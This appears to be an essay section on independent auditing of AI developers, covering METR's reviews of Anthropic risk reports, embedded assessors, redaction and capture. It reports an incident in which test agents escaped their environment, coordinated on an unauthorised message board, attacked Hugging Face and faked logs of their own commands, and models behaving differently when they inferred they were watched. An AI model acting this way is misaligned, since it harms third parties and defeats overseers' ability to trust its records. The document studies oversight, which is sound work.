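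Customers must also notice when a company leaves something out, and act on it. In a study published in 2000, the economist Alan Mathios looked at salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Low-fat dressings already carried labels, but most of the fattiest ones did not. If shoppers had inferred that unlabelled dressings were high in fat, they would have learned little from the new labels. But sales of the fattiest dressings fell after the labels appeared. People who can't work out what a missing fat content means will probably do worse with a missing section of a safety report.

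A single score describes an AI developer poorly. A company can publish an excellent refusal rate without disclosing who can copy its models' weights, and readers may not realise that anything is missing. If every developer had to answer a fixed list of questions, even if only with "we decline to say", readers could see the gaps.

### When the company refuses

Auditors can state in their conclusion that a developer has not disclosed something, so they don't have to rely on readers to notice the omission. The table shows how this could work for a developer that promised not to release any model before it passed its safety tests.

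| What the auditor finds | Type of conclusion | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withheld the test records for one of its ten releases | Qualified | "Except for the March release, for which we received no test records, the developer followed its rule." |
| The developer withheld all test records | Disclaimer | "We could not obtain enough evidence to reach a conclusion." |
| The records show that half the releases skipped the tests | Adverse | "The developer did not follow its rule." |

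A refusal by itself does not justify an adverse conclusion, which needs evidence that the claim is wrong. The unravelling argument supports Brundage and colleagues' proposal to count unjustified refusals against a company, at least when the company could easily have produced the evidence. However, an automatic adverse conclusion would treat a company that had a real security reason for refusing like one that broke its promise. A more accurate report would state what the auditor asked for, what the company refused and the reason it gave.

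A disclaimer works as a threat only if it harms the company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally rejects a listed company's accounts if missing evidence led the auditor to disclaim or qualify the opinion. No regulator applies a similar rule to audits of AI developers, but a large customer could state in its contract that a disclaimer counts as a failed audit.

### A year of reviews at Anthropic

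METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing so far to the full cycle. For the first, a pilot in October 2025, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and promised another review if the public text changed in a way that affected its opinion.

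The next round was less favorable to Anthropic, which had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion, even after METR updated its assessment to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR did not have to start afresh because it could draw partly on private information from the previous round.

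Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developer did not intend, into eight claims. Two of these are that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company would probably stop serious harm from known problems. Separating the claims makes it easier for a reviewer to examine some of them in depth. Suppose a reviewer picks two of the eight at random to examine closely each round. A false claim then has a 25% chance of being examined in one round. If the company repeats the claim in four reports, the chance that it is examined at least once is 68%.

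In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

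Some readers of Anthropic's internal version of the report thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that appeared only in that version. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to leave these examples out of the public report. But without them, even a careful reader would have thought too highly of the monitoring and could not have discovered the mistake from the public text.

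This round was also shallower than some earlier ones. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

METR did a deeper review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic supplied extensive internal data as well as the private report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is useful because it concerns a threshold that the company set for itself. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report, so anyone comparing the two reports needs to check which threshold each one used.

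An outside request for records can help a company find problems before the requester reads them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff gathering transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR did not need access to any model's internals for its request to have this effect.

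Repeating disclosures across companies would also let readers compare them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored AI. METR sent each company a private report, then published a joint report after the companies approved which private information it could reveal. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company had just released a model.

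### Embedded assessors

A review by correspondence is slow, and outside reviewers can ask only about things they know exist. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to that of staff. The assessor can hear about a problem at a meeting and look it up the same afternoon.

Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive such access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's published conclusions, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require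 the removal of certain sensitive information. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study how models behave and how they work internally. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

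The agreed scope matters as much as the redaction rules because it determines whether an assessor can investigate in more depth when necessary. An assessor permitted to examine only the monitoring software, for example, has to stop when a question involves the training data.

Evaluators on short placements had already found weaknesses that no document would have revealed. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which evaluators spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found new weaknesses. These exercises tested controls, and they show some of what an outsider can establish without examining a model's weights.

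Working inside a company can also affect the evidence an assessor collects. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce found models gave slightly more cautious answers when they inferred that the user was an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but an embedded assessor should run some tests from accounts that look like ordinary customers'.

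### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows that repeated rounds of disclosure can work well, but that an agreed scope can leave out a lot.

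The investigators planned a single two-day visit. They made three visits, totaling six days, because they found gaps in the evidence with each draft of their report.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | Question still open |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | How had OpenAI built the datasets? |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | How much relevant activity was missing? |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 from a broader search, for a total of about 1,300 | What happened in the small share still missing? |

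The extra rounds changed the findings. OpenAI had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in, which would tend to leave out agents that helped in other ways. The larger set came from a search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board. To check the set's coverage, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the new set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. On the last visit, they also learned that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

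The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some had experimented with falsifying the records of their own commands, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but an auditor who relies on logs now has to consider whether the model could have altered them.

The inquiry was limited to seven agreed questions, on matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for one of these questions, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in spread, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the company's fixes were adequate. A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI would probably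 care more about these topics than about the agents' reasoning.

The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They could read what the model had done but couldn't test whether it would do the same under different conditions. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation, which is slightly too strong because OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate key findings for its own report.

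OpenAI held the inquiry voluntarily. According to Goyal and colleagues, the incident did not trigger California's mandatory reporting rules, which define a critical safety incident narrowly. The Decoder reported that METR has proposed that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and submit the most serious to deeper investigation. If a law set the threshold for deeper investigation, a company could not avoid the second round by declining to invite investigators.

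### Capture

Auditors who work in a company's office may become reluctant to criticise its staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

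Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but the comparison fails on access because a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave.

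Regulators with legal authority can also be captured by the companies they oversee. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

METR's Hugging Face report contains unusually direct evidence of this pressure. The investigators wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Most auditors never admit to such influence, and the disclosure helps readers, but it also confirms that evaluators who depend on being invited back are not fully free in what they write.

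In METR's favour, it took no payment from OpenAI for the inquiry apart from free computing credits, and it has published several conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to write that a client's report fails to support its main claim. Still, so far in 2026, METR has agreed in both reviews of the August report that the risk was low, so nobody has seen what would happen if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

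Companies could reduce the danger by rotating the people they embed and by using several evaluators who don't depend on one another. In the study of supplier audits, auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before, which gives some support for rotation. However, each new team has to learn how the company works. A guaranteed period of access, which the company could end only for a stated cause, would address Gyges's point about revocation more directly than either measure.

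### Redaction

Chiodo objects to any right to redact, and told Krywko that a company reserving that right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei replies that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards remains wary and expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions more than technical ones.

The first large test came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers.

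METR had secured the right to say that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is like an accountant's note about missing records, except that METR saw the evidence and only the reader didn't. Readers can therefore tell how much they are taking on trust, but not whether METR interpreted the evidence well. This matters because METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

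Chiodo goes too far in rejecting all redaction, since a report that explained how to steal a model's weights would be worse than no report. But some claims need much less redaction than others. The dates of safety tests and signatures are of little use to a competitor, so a developer could publish an audit of its release rule almost in full. Evidence about how quickly AI is improving a company's research would be much more useful to its rivals. For such claims, a second evaluator with access to the unredacted report could check the first evaluator's judgment. Brundage and colleagues go further in their third AI Assurance Level, under which an oversight body would receive unredacted reports.

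Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views and spot evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. She took part in the Hugging Face inquiry and thinks its report came fairly close to this ideal, although it left out the prompts that the investigators gave their AI tools. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had over 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the omitted ones in the public report.

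### Too many documents and too few people

A company can also defeat an audit by answering requests with too many documents. Chiodo told Krywko that handing an auditor a million documents has "exactly the same effect" as handing over none, because the auditor can't get anything done either way. He wants auditors to have access mainly to people.

The Hugging Face inquiry came close to testing this. The message board contained 1.2 million entries, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The three investigators could not read all of this, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and sometimes uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.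 METR couldn't rule out that the agents doing the analysis had lied.

Chiodo's "exactly the same effect" is an exaggeration, since the investigators did reconstruct most of what happened, and no interview could have told them what 1,200 agents had written to one another. But the investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the datasets were assembled. Interviews are most useful for this kind of question. An engineer can say in five minutes which of a thousand log files matters, and the auditor can then check the answer against the file.

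Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for each role in the development team. A six-person team can't meet that standard at a company with thousands of employees. But it can bring in a specialist when a question about, say, chip security remains unanswered, if its agreement with the company lets it add people partway through the audit.
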